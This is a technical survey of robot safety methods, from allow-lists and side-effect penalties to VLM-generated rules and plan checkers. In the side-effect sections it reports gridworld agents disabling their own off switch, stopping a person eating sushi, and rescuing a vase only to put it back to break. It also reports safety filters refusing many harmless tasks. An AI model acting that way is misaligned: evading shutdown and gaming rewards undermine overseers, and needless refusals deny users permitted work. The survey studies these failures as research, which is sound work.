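Safety Chip's rules work as a deny-list. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids, so the rules don't prevent a hazard that everyone forgot. An allow-list forbids everything it doesn't list, so a forgotten entry makes the robot less convenient to use, but not less safe.

Ordinary LTL can forbid any object the checker has a name for. If a home has 105 named objects and the owner permits the robot to grab 20 of them, the specification contains `G ¬is_grabbed(x)` for each of the other 85. These rules cannot mention an object that has no name, so the part of the system that accepts commands has to refuse by default, carrying out "grab" only when the recognizer has matched the object in view to a permitted name. The recognizer must also be able to return "none of these", because if it always returns the closest name, it may identify a can of solvent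 as a soda can.

Even a perfect allow-list limits only what the robot handles, but the robot's actions also affect things it never picks up. If pans are permitted, the robot could set a hot one down on a tea towel that nobody listed.

### Object bans in practice

Google DeepMind has published a set of object bans in full. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a fleet of robots that collected training data in four office buildings over seven months. A vision-language model described each scene, a language model proposed tasks, and a further query to a language model accepted or rejected each one. Both steps used a list of written rules. Apart from a general instruction not to injure people, the safety rules and the rules about the robot's physical limits forbade:

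- tasks involving humans, animals or living things;
- sharp objects, such as a knife;
- electrical objects, such as a computer or tablet;
- lifting anything heavier than a book;
- tasks that need two arms.

The paper's summary of the rules also mentions fragile objects, but the printed rules do not. None of them mentions heat, liquids or chemicals.

The bans prevent robots from doing some ordinary work. The filter blocked a robot from cutting paper with scissors and from picking up a fire extinguisher. Read strictly, the electrical rule would exclude every kitchen appliance, and the rule about living things would exclude houseplants. The researchers' sample answers in the filter's prompt are looser. They allow putting beans into a coffee grinder and pouring water from a kettle into a plant, though both jobs go to a human operator. The kettle example doesn't specify whether the water is cold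 or has just boiled.

In a sample of 259 proposed tasks, people judged 31 unsafe or infeasible. The filter rejected 17 of these, but it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its refusals were unnecessary. The human operators rejected the 14 bad tasks that got through.

Besides giving the robots rules, the staff removed unsafe objects from the rooms beforehand and kept a supervisor within sight of the robots unless the workspace was barricaded. Clearing the room works for any hazard that a person recognizes, even if the robot's vocabulary has no predicate for it. It is better suited to an office where robots collect data than to a kitchen where people cook.

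*AutoRT* also contains something close to an allow-list of actions. One of its learned controllers accepted only commands to pick things up, place them, move one near another, stand them upright, knock them down, and open or close them. Pouring, cutting and heating are not on this list, so the controller could not accept those tasks, and nobody had to write a rule against them. But a permitted action can still cause damage depending on the object and its surroundings, such as knocking down a full mug beside a laptop.

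The home-robot maker 1X has set a similar limit for its humanoid, NEO. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the company's chief executive says NEO cannot pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. This limit affects even unloading the dishwasher, which Merritt (2026) lists among NEO's advertised chores, because a dishwasher usually contains knives and its dishes are hot when the cycle ends. A ban on the name "knife" covers the knives, but the dishes soon cool, so the robot or its remote operator has to be able to tell whether they are still hot.

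### A permitted mug full of boiling water

Suppose the owner's allow-list includes mugs. The checker permits `is_grabbed(mug)` whether the mug is empty or full of boiling water, because the name is the same either way. Many other household objects have the same problem.

| Permitted object | Condition that makes it dangerous | What the robot could not do if it were banned |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Full of boiling water | Set or clear the table |
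| Dishcloth | Soaked in bleach | Wipe surfaces |
| Plate | Just out of the oven | Serve food |
| Chair | Someone is standing on it | Tidy the dining room |

An allow-list is safe only if every entry is harmless in all the conditions that share its label. This is the same as the least strict safe rule given by the criterion for expressible hazards. Forbidding by default differs from permitting by default in how it treats things nobody thought about, so it doesn't help with mugs, which the owner has thought about and put on the list.

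The owner could permit only cool, empty mugs, but that needs predicates for temperature and contents. A weaker option uses the mug's location as a stand-in:

`G ((¬is_grabbed(mug) ∧ X is_grabbed(mug)) → is_in(mug, cupboard))`

This rule uses only Safety Chip's predicates. It lets the robot grasp a mug only if the mug was in the cupboard one step earlier, because mugs in the cupboard are nearly always empty and cool. The robot can set the table but never clear it, because a mug on the table may still have tea in it.

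### Penalizing change

Some researchers try to avoid listing hazards by discouraging unnecessary change of any kind. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty β·d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′ and β sets how heavily that distance counts.

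Their measure, relative reachability, counts the states that the agent can no longer get to:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x in any number of steps and 0 if it cannot.

A robot can stand at A or B, with a vase on the direct path between them. The vase is intact or broken, which gives four states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four. Once it is broken, the robot can reach only the two with a broken vase. Going around the vase gives d = 0, and walking through it gives d = 2/4 = 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points, so the robot takes the detour if the shortcut is worth only 1. The same arithmetic lets a robot break an egg if the reward for an omelette is 50. No one has to tell the robot that broken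 vases are bad, but the penalty doesn't forbid breaking them, because a large enough reward will outweigh it.

If the state omits the vase and records only the robot's position, there are two states, each reachable from the other, and d is 0 whichever route the robot takes. The penalty can depend only on differences that the state represents, just as a rule can depend only on differences between labels. Relative reachability doesn't require a list of hazards, but someone still has to list the features that the state includes.

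Whether the robot is penalized for putting the cloth on the stove depends on which features the state records. If the state records only whether the stove is on and whether the cloth is lying on it, the robot can always take the cloth off again, so putting it there incurs no penalty in the simplest version. If the state also records whether the cloth is scorched, the penalty applies, because scorching is permanent. But the robot would then have to foresee the scorching, and without a feature for heat, it could at best learn how often a cloth scorches on a stove that is off, averaged over hot and cold stoves. That average could make it cautious around all stoves, which is close to the outright ban.

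A penalty also needs a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in small simulated grid worlds. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because that would have been an irreversible change. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The third baseline compared each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoided both problems.

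These results come from very simple worlds. The exact measure requires computing reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds. A kitchen described by only 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but whoever picks those states would again decide which changes count.

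### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change through a set of side goals, called auxiliary reward functions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action a in state s the penalty

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still expect for side goal i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent divides this sum by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward. An action that ruins the agent's chances at many side goals therefore becomes expensive. So does an action that greatly improves them, which is meant to discourage the agent from, for example, disabling its own off switch.

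In the gridworlds, as few as five random side goals were enough for the agent to avoid a side effect that nobody had described to it. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because most goals depend on the same things, so an agent that can still pursue random goals can probably still pursue the right one.

However, each random goal assigns a reward to every represented state. The gridworld states included the crate, the vase and the person, so the random goals could depend on them. If the state omits the stove's temperature, no goal can depend on it, no matter how many goals the designer generates.

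The simplest version also missed delayed effects. The agent disabled its off switch because, one step later, it would have been running whether or not it had done so. Many household accidents are also delayed. One step after the robot leaves an empty pan on a lit burner, almost nothing has changed. Turner and colleagues propose simulating several further steps before comparing, which helps if the model can predict what happens to a hot pan.

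*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores and adjusts λ during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The scores need not come from a fixed list of features, so this version could in principle respond to hazards outside such a list. But the guarantee covers only outcomes that someone counts as undesirable, and the adjustment depends on feedback about them, so a scorched cloth that no one reports would not make the system more careful.

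Some recent robotics work uses related ideas. Kim and colleagues count any irreversible loss of the robot's ability to recover during a long task as a safety failure, even if nothing breaks. Balaji and colleagues' damage scores resemble a side-effect penalty that applies only to harm, but an engineer must write a formula for each kind of damage.

### Asking which features may change

People often know about dangers that the robot cannot represent. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, describes an agent that sorts the features of its world into free to change, locked, and unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, so it works from an allow-list of changes.

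In their example, the agent has to reach a switch in a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The fastest route dirties the carpet. Others require moving a box and opening a door, or walking around the boxes and opening the same door. The agent works out the best route for each possible combination of permissions and finds that one box and one door never matter, so it does not ask about them.

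If the agent can ask only one question, it picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose, with invented times, that it already has a safe route of 10 minutes, that the carpet route takes 4, and that opening the door while leaving the boxes alone takes 8. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door would have been free, so it takes 10 minutes instead of 8 and loses 2. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet would have been free, so it loses 6. It therefore asks about the carpet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, covers an agent that has no safe route yet and asks as few questions as possible to find one or prove that none exists.

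By asking the user, this method can cover a hazard the agent cannot describe, provided the hazard comes with a change the agent can describe. The boxes may contain something fragile, and the agent has a feature for their position but none for their contents. When the agent asks whether it may move a box, the user, who knows what is inside, takes the contents into account.

Tsai and colleagues' lamp example does not meet this condition. If the user has agreed that the lamp may move and the robot has no feature for the cord, the robot has no reason to ask about the cord, so it moves the lamp and the pitcher falls. The planner assumes its model of what each action does is complete, but the model is wrong about the pitcher.

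Permissions can also go out of date. A user who says in the morning that the cloth may go on the stove is thinking of a cold stove. Zhang and colleagues note that a permission could depend on other features. For example, interior doors may stay open while the exterior doors are shut. The user could limit the cloth permission to a cold stove only if the agent had a feature for heat. Otherwise the agent would have to ask every time, which the researchers wanted to avoid because it would be "unbearably tedious" for the user.

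### When the model leaves something out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews these methods and others and reaches a similar conclusion. Penalties and constraints on features depend heavily on how well the agent's state represents the world, and that state often includes only what the task needs. The paper describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The machines treated both as dirt. A penalty for change would have helped only if their state had distinguished feces from dust, or a sleeping woman's hair from dirt.

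Most of the methods in the review also target side effects that matter but are not safety-critical. In the researchers' own approach, the agent learns from user feedback where side effects occur and avoids them as long as this does not impair its main task too much. They say this is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because the agent prioritizes its main task.

A person can also change the surroundings so that the missing feature no longer matters. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the agent's model does not include the rug. The user could penalize the agent or rearrange the room, for instance by rolling up the rug. Google's staff similarly removed unsafe objects from the offices. Changing the surroundings works only if someone recognizes the hazard before the robot arrives.

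### The qualification problem

Allow-lists and change penalties both depend on a complete list, either of permitted things or of relevant features. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains why such lists are hard to finish. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. Even after someone writes all this down, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated." The boat might leak, or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

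McCarthy asked when an action succeeds, but the same difficulty arises in deciding when it is safe. Putting a cloth on the stove is safe only if the surface is cool and free of spilled oil, the cloth is not soaked in solvent, no pilot light is burning underneath, and nobody is about to switch on the burner. Each of these conditions needs a predicate, and there are others.

His answer was to assume that an action works unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the known facts. He called this rule of conjecture circumscription, and a new fact can overturn its conclusions. People reason like this constantly, and it does little harm in a planner for crossing a river, which can look for another way if the boat leaks. A safety checker that made the same assumption would treat an action as harmless if it had no record of a danger. With the seven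 predicates, it would let the robot put the cloth on a hot stove.

The strictest alternative is to permit an action only after proving that nothing makes it dangerous. No action would pass, because the list of possible dangers is endless, so every practical allow-list relies on some unproven assumptions. The entry "mugs may be grabbed", for example, assumes that mugs have no dangerous condition worth worrying about. That is a poor assumption for a mug, though a reasonable one for a dry sponge, so designers could reserve unconditional permission for objects with few dangerous conditions and accept that the robot will do fewer kinds of chores.

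Change penalties can also miss indirect effects, a difficulty that *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) calls the ramification problem. If nobody described how the lamp can drag the pitcher, the model predicts that the pitcher will stay where it is. Moving the lamp then adds no penalty for the broken glass, even if all the relevant features are present.

A planner can also add qualifications as it runs into them. The system in *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (2024) prompts a language model to explain why an action failed and write the missing precondition in plain English. The system then checks whether the available predicates and numerical functions, which include temperatures, can express that precondition. Learning from failure does little harm when the mistake is putting milk on a sandwich, but with boiling water the failure may be a burn. And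 if the predicates cannot express the new precondition, the planner still needs another predicate.

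## Can a vision or language model supply the missing words while the robot works?

An engineer who lacks a predicate can have a model propose one. Vision-language models have learned from text and pictures that wet floors are slippery and that forks do not belong in toasters, so a robot can send one a camera image and get back safety rules for that room. Brunke and colleagues' filter, which asks GPT-4o about each object on a table, was an early system of this kind. In every such system, the model can fill part of the vocabulary with any word, but another part stays fixed, like Safety Chip's seven predicates, and that part determines which hazards the system still cannot express.

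### New objects, fixed commands

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, a checker for mobile robots. Its designers write a few general rules in English, such as not physically harming anyone, and a language model turns them into LTL formulas for the place where the robot is working. The formulas can use only propositions from the set AP(M, F), where M is the robot's current map and F is the list of commands the robot can carry out. Each proposition applies a command to something on the map. If the only command is `goto` and the map has two regions, the whole vocabulary is `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`.

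The list of objects can grow while the robot works. When the mapping software detects a person, it adds them to the map, and the model can then write `G ¬goto(person)`. Until then, no proposition mentions the person. In one run on a real robot, the map was empty at the start, so RoboGuard generated no constraints. It added a rule against approaching a person only after the robot had found one.

The commands are fixed. `goto(stove)` describes what the robot does and carries no information about the stove, so no formula can mention heat.

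The system in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets the user state rules aloud while the robot drives. A language model turns each instruction into a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The object field accepts any description, and image-recognition software looks for a match in the camera image. The other fields are fixed, so "be quiet around the bed" has to become a distance, a speed limit or both. That works well enough, since a slow robot is probably a quiet one. "Stay out of the nursery while the baby is asleep" would lose the part about the baby, because the template has no field for a condition. Feng and colleagues say designers can add fields as models improve, but someone still has to foresee each new field and write the code that enforces it.

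### Any object and four operators

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, most of whom also worked on RoboGuard, describe a system called CORE. It steers a robot through places for which nobody has supplied a map or a list of rules. The robot has a depth camera, and some other program, the nominal controller, tells it where to go. CORE repeats four steps:

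1. A VLM receives the camera image and a prompt that describes general categories, such as objects that signal danger nearby and surfaces meant for travel, without naming particular objects. It writes a short justification and then lists safe and unsafe regions. Each region is an object name combined with a spatial operator, as in `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)`.
2. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to any named thing, finds each object in the image. A program then applies the operators to these pixels.
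3. The program joins all the safe regions and removes all the unsafe ones. It projects the result onto a floor plan with 20 cm cells and counts, for each cell, how many of the points seen there were safe. A cell is safe if at least half of them were.
4. A filter like Brunke and colleagues' changes the nominal controller's command as little as possible while keeping the robot inside the safe area.

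A pixel that belongs to no safe region counts as unsafe, so CORE works like an allow-list for surfaces. The object names are completely open, but there are only four operators:

- `ON(x)` covers the pixels of a surface, such as a floor or a sidewalk.
- `NEAR(x)` covers the pixels of a solid object that the robot must not hit. Despite its name, it has the same implementation as `ON`, and the two differ only in the instructions to the VLM.
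- `AROUND(x)` enlarges the object's pixels with a 50-pixel brush, for people and warning signs.
- `BETWEEN(x)` covers the smallest convex shape containing every x in view, such as a row of traffic cones.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. They ran 12 tasks five times each. In half of the tasks, the nominal controller steered the robot toward a hazard, for example through a line of cones or within a meter of a working forklift. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot finished a safe task or stayed out of the forbidden area in an unsafe one.

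| Method | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | All 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by a person | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Rules written before the start by a language model | 93.3% | 16.6% | 55.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because the language model had the same instructions and operators as CORE but no camera image. It wrote generic rules that worked only for obvious cases, such as prominent warning signs. Most of CORE's advantage therefore came from having the image.

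On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, divided evenly between safe and unsafe tasks. Most failures happened because the system put a constraint in the wrong place or failed to detect an object, although the VLM had chosen a reasonable rule.

The VLM in these tests was Gemma 3 27B, an open model that the researchers compressed and ran on a single graphics card. On 100 test images, it predicted the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases and the safe regions in 91%. The smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 67% and 83%. The larger model's scores fell to 77% and 61% when it was asked for regions without a justification.

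### What the operators leave out

Because the names are open-ended, the model can put a condition into a name. For example, it could apply `AROUND(boiling_pot)` only when the image shows steam, without needing a new operator. No rule over Safety Chip's seven predicates can do this. Naming conditions this way does not help when they are invisible, as with a glass stove top that is still cooling.

The operators can only mark part of the floor as allowed or forbidden, which leaves out several kinds of hazard:

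- **Speed.** CORE can keep the robot away from a crib but cannot make it pass slowly.
- **Distance.** `AROUND` does not take a number. If the brush adds 25 pixels on each side, the simulated camera's geometry gives a sideways margin of about 27 cm for something 3 meters away and 64 cm at 7 meters. A standing adult, a running child and a wet-floor sign at the same distance all get the same margin.
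- **Height.** The floor plan is flat, so it cannot represent the space above a laptop.
- **Two kinds of object.** `BETWEEN` accepts only one name, so it can describe the gap between two cones but not the gap between a cook and the oven.
- **Time.** No operator means "until it has cooled" or "for twenty minutes".

*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* adds that CORE's regions do not depend on the task, so they are the same whether the robot is carrying coffee or a sponge. Its own system, built for a robot arm, gives a VLM both the image and the instruction. The VLM can reject a task outright, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it names pairs of objects and one of five relations to avoid: above, below, inside, between, or collision. For example, the pair (cup, laptop) with "above" keeps the robot from carrying coffee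 over the laptop but still lets it carry a sponge there.

In six simulated scenes, three of them harmless, this system finished 81.4% of runs without a violation, against 51.7% for plain obstacle avoidance. The image mattered here too, since the VLM wrongly rejected 30 of 90 harmless tasks when it received a written description of the scene instead, and none when it saw the image. The relations still leave out time, and the researchers leave hazards that grow with the length of exposure or depend on earlier actions for future work.

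CORE's operators are reasonable for a robot that only drives, since keeping it off part of the floor prevents most of the harm it can do. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that the operators can't express time and suggest signal temporal logic for scenes that change. For a robot that cooks, most of the missing hazards would also need new operators, along with code to ground each one.

### A guarantee of 90%

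Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a theorem about cases where the VLM overlooks something. Let m(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a new image reveals an unsafe region at distance r. Let γ be the share of situations in which this bound does not hold, perhaps because the model never understands a certain kind of sign. If the robot collects enough images before it reaches any unassessed place, the probability that it ever enters an unsafe region is at most δ, which includes γ.

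The worked example assumes a robot driving at 0.35 m/s toward a hazard 4 meters away, with a new answer from the VLM about every three seconds. This gives the VLM three chances to notice the hazard. The example uses a detection rate of 75% rather than the measured 85%, to be cautious. If the three chances were independent, the VLM would miss the hazard all three times in 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of cases. The theorem's calculation is more conservative and certifies δ = 0.1, so the robot should complete 90% of its trips safely.

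The images are not independent, because consecutive pictures of the same corridor look alike. The theorem allows for this through γ, but the paper gives two values for it. The main text reserves a third of the permitted risk for γ, while the appendix calculation sets it to zero, a choice the researchers call not conservative. If all the misses came from situations that the model never gets right, more images would not help and the guarantee would fall to 75%. The true figure probably lies in between. In one simulated run, the VLM listed a trash can and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe but missed a wet-floor sign in plain view. It handled the same task correctly in the other four runs.

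The simulation results are consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it. CORE avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 unsafe runs, but a system with a true success rate of only 85% would do at least that well about one time in seven. The 100 images used to measure the detection rate came from the same experimental setup, so anyone using CORE in a home would need to measure the rate again there. The theorem also covers only unsafe regions, so δ does not measure hazards such as a robot dripping bleach on floor it is permitted to cross.

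### Predicates written as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) lets the model write its own predicates as short pieces of Python. A household agent based on GPT-4o proposes actions in the AI2-THOR simulator, and a separate VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each one before the agent carries it out.

One check looks for dangers in the current scene. The VLM lists the visible objects with their names, states and material properties, such as being sharp, and adds the robot's own state. The system then searches a memory of earlier cases, each with an action, a situation, some reasoning about the danger and the matching code. It gives every stored case the score

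S = ω [0.6 · cos(action, stored action) + 0.4 · cos(situation, stored situation)],

where cos measures how similar two texts are, and ω gives more weight to whichever of the labels "benign" and "risky" is rarer in the memory. The three highest-scoring cases go to the VLM as examples. It reasons about the new situation and writes one or more conditions, for instance whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. A Python interpreter evaluates them, and if any of them signals a risk, the system blocks the action. The new case then enters the memory if its code ran without errors. Code can run perfectly and still test for the wrong thing, so this filter does not keep bad predicates out.

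The other check concerns order. At the start of a task, the VLM reads the instruction and derives temporal rules in three fixed patterns, which correspond to LTL formulas:

- A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on: `¬turn_on(microwave) W remove(fork, microwave)`.
- An obligation requires a follow-up within a number of steps, such as `G (turn_on(stove) → (X turn_off(stove) ∨ X X turn_off(stove)))`.
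- An adjacency rule requires the follow-up immediately: `G (a → X b)`.

If the agent is about to break one of these rules, the system inserts the missing action into the plan and then lets the agent continue.

The tests used SafeAgentBench, with three kinds of agent and several competing safeguards. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge whether each action is harmful, and AgentSpec applies rules people wrote in advance. The table shows averages over the three agents.

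| Safeguard | Harmful instructions carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

Generated predicates blocked nearly as many harmful instructions as possible while still letting the agent do ordinary work, and none of the alternatives did both. The result for long tasks was much weaker. Agents produced safe plans more than three times as often as they did without a safeguard, but they still failed to do so for almost two thirds of these tasks.

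Many of the harmful instructions also state the hazard, as in "Pour water on laptop while it is turned on." *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) counts SafeAgentBench among the benchmarks that place the hazard in the request, and instead tests harmless requests in dangerous scenes. In one task, someone who needs the cutting board asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The *RoboSafe* figures do not show how well generated predicates would handle a case like that. The memory also started with eight cases based on the benchmark's own training portion, so it suited the test questions.

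This system opens the vocabulary further than the others covered so far, since the model can write any condition that Python can evaluate, as long as it refers to facts the VLM has extracted from the image. The temporal rules are more restricted. They follow three patterns and count steps rather than minutes. They are also derived from the instruction, so they can miss hazards it leaves out. For example, a person who asks for a cloth to go on the stove usually does not mention that they have just finished cooking.

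Code can also use facts that a camera cannot supply. *LabGuard* (2026) turns a written laboratory rule against mixing chemicals with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, into a check that the destination container does not already hold an incompatible substance. If the controller proposes a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach, the monitor blocks it. The check provides the predicate for contents that Safety Chip's vocabulary lacks, but it is only as reliable as the system's information about what is in each container.

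### Rules kept as English sentences

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses safety rules in plain English instead of formal propositions. The rules are kept in a Constraint Space, which grows as the robot works.

For each task, GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words. A small neural network combines the description with the instruction and selects the rules that apply. GPT-5.5 then plans with the selected rules in its prompt, and a second vision-language model, the Safety Inspector, reviews the plan. If the Inspector rejects the plan, it writes out every rule it considers applicable, including any that were missing, and the planner tries again with that set. After three rejections, the robot calls for human help. GPT-5.5 also reviews the Inspector's corrections, and any new rule it approves joins the Constraint Space.

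Rules written in English can express any hazard, but the plans are limited to ready-made actions such as `Grasp` and `Put`. In one test on a real arm, the robot had to put a ball into a brush pot with a bottle standing close by, and the planner responded to the safety rule by moving the bottle first. This worked because the robot can move a bottle with a `Grasp` and a `Put`. A rule such as "keep a full cup level" can enter the Constraint Space just as easily, but `Grasp(cup)` followed by `Put(cup, shelf)` is the same plan whether or not the arm tilts the cup, so the Inspector can't tell from the plan whether the robot will follow the rule.

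Three of the paper's results look hard to reconcile. The first is the accuracy of the small network that selects rules, which Wu and colleagues trained on 50 scenes and tested on 150 unseen combinations of task and scene, with 93 candidate rules. The network found 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 40.2% of the rules it selected were correct. Picking the same number of rules by similarity of wording found 24.3% of the applicable rules. If eight rules apply to a scene, the network will on average find three and add four or five that do not apply. It selected exactly the right set in 4 of the 150 cases.

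The second result is that the Inspector recovered about 98% of missing rules. Wu and colleagues tested it on 30 other scenes, with 390 plans to review, and defined the score as

REC = q / (m − n),

where m is the number of rules relevant to those scenes, n is the number of these that the Inspector had already received, and q is how many of the rest it wrote by itself. Suppose that people had listed 100 relevant rules and the Inspector received 50 of them. A score of 98% would mean that it produced 49 of the other 50.

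The benchmark already contained the "missing" rules, but the Inspector did not receive them. A hazard that no annotator thought of is not part of m, so overlooking it cannot lower the score. The 98% is good evidence that a VLM can reproduce the precautions people would list for a tabletop scene. It does not measure whether the model finds hazards that people miss, which the robot would need when its rules do not cover a situation. The score also counts only hits, so an Inspector could list every precaution it could think of without being penalized. Under a stricter measure, which required the whole correction, rules and plan together, to match the reference exactly, between 35.3% and 67.1% of corrections succeeded, depending on the model.

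The low and high figures therefore belong to different stages. A small network picks rules before planning and misses 62.5% of them, and a large model, the Inspector, then looks at the image and the plan and fills the gaps. The two miss rates, 62.5% and 2%, can't be multiplied to conclude that just over 1% of rules stay uncovered, because they come from different scenes and the Inspector writes rules only after it has rejected a plan. If it passes a dangerous plan, the gaps stay. It passed or rejected plans correctly in 90.0% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the model used.

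The third result comes from a test of the full system, which went through 50 scenes in five groups of ten and learned from each group before starting the next. A person checked whether the final plan was safe and complete.

| Scenes already processed | Applicable rules found | Selected rules that were correct | Plans judged safe and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 20.5% | 53.3% | 4 of 10 |
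| 20 | 46.2% | 40.0% | 2 of 10 |
| 30 | 43.6% | 48.6% | 2 of 10 |
| 40 | 23.1% | 60.0% | 5 of 10 |

The network clearly learned something, since it started by selecting no rules. But the number of good plans fell while the network was finding the most rules, and peaked when the share of rules found had dropped by half. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in difficulty between the groups of scenes. With ten scenes in each group, a rise from three good plans to five could also be chance. Over the whole run, 16 of 50 scenes ended with a good plan, so the high recovery rate did not make planning reliable.

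A system can add safety rules during operation without gaining any new predicates. *AutoSpec* (2026) automatically revises the safety rules of LLM agents, but it builds them from a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates per field. It can find a rule that its designers forgot only if the library already contains the predicates that rule needs.

### The guarantee now rests on the model

The systems differ in how much the model can supply and in what happens to its rules afterwards.

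| System | What the model can supply | What stays fixed | What enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Formulas about any mapped object | The robot's commands | Formal check of the plan |
| Feng and colleagues | Any object description | Five fields | Controller that simulates possible movements |
| CORE | Any object or surface | Four operators on a floor plan | Mathematical filter on movement |
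| *RoboSafe* | Conditions in Python | Facts taken from the image, three temporal patterns | Python interpreter |
| Wu and colleagues | Rules in English | The planner's actions | Another VLM |

RoboGuard's formulas can mention very little compared with rules written in English, which can mention anything. But a program can check the formulas exactly, while only another model can judge whether a plan obeys the English rules.

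*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* proves that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies the generated formula, whatever plan the language model proposed. An expert approved the formula in Safety Chip, but another language model writes it in RoboGuard, and the researchers acknowledge that safety depends on how well the formula matches what the designer means by safety. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) explains that engineers value separately verified checks because they stop bad plans no matter how unreliable the planner is. A check loses part of that independence when a language model also writes the rules.

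How many hazards are missed depends on the model and on the form of its answer. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* compared seven models on its tabletop scenes, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a fixed set of functions for stating hazards. With the functions, GPT-6 missed 3.8% of the hazards, Claude Fable 5.1 missed 10.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 23.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.7% with the ordinary prompt, whereas GPT-4o did better with the functions, missing 7.5% instead of 25.0%. According to the paper, a stronger model can replace a weaker one without any change to the rest of the system. That is an advantage over hand-written rules, but each replacement needs a new test, because a stronger model may do worse with the same functions.

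Without a model, a robot usually has to rely on an incomplete list of hand-written rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules cover 60% of the hazards in a home and always work, while a model proposes the right rule for 85% of all hazards. Together they would stop 60% + 0.85 × 40% = 94%, provided that the model's misses are unrelated to the gaps in the list. They may well be related, since the model learned about danger from what people have written and could miss the same hazards that the rule writers did.

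The combination also requires that the model can add prohibitions but never lift one. The designs of CORE and *RoboSafe* meet this requirement: CORE subtracts every unsafe region from the safe ones, and in *RoboSafe* a single triggered predicate is enough to block an action. The Safety Inspector does not meet it, because it can remove rules as inappropriate and could therefore remove a necessary one.

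Using the same model in several roles weakens a system further. In the Constraint Space planner, GPT-5.5 describes the scene, plans the actions and approves the Inspector's new rules. If the model misses the lamp cord when describing the scene, it is likely to miss it again when reviewing a rule about the cord.

Human review would restore some of the lost assurance. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules for several kinds of agent, including household ones. The rules worked well overall, but some were too closely tied to particular examples and others too abstract, and the paper concludes that people need to validate and correct them. Nobody can review CORE's rules while it is driving, since it produces new ones every few seconds. But the Constraint Space's rules are readable sentences that persist from one task to the next, so an owner or a manufacturer could review the new ones at the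 end of the day.

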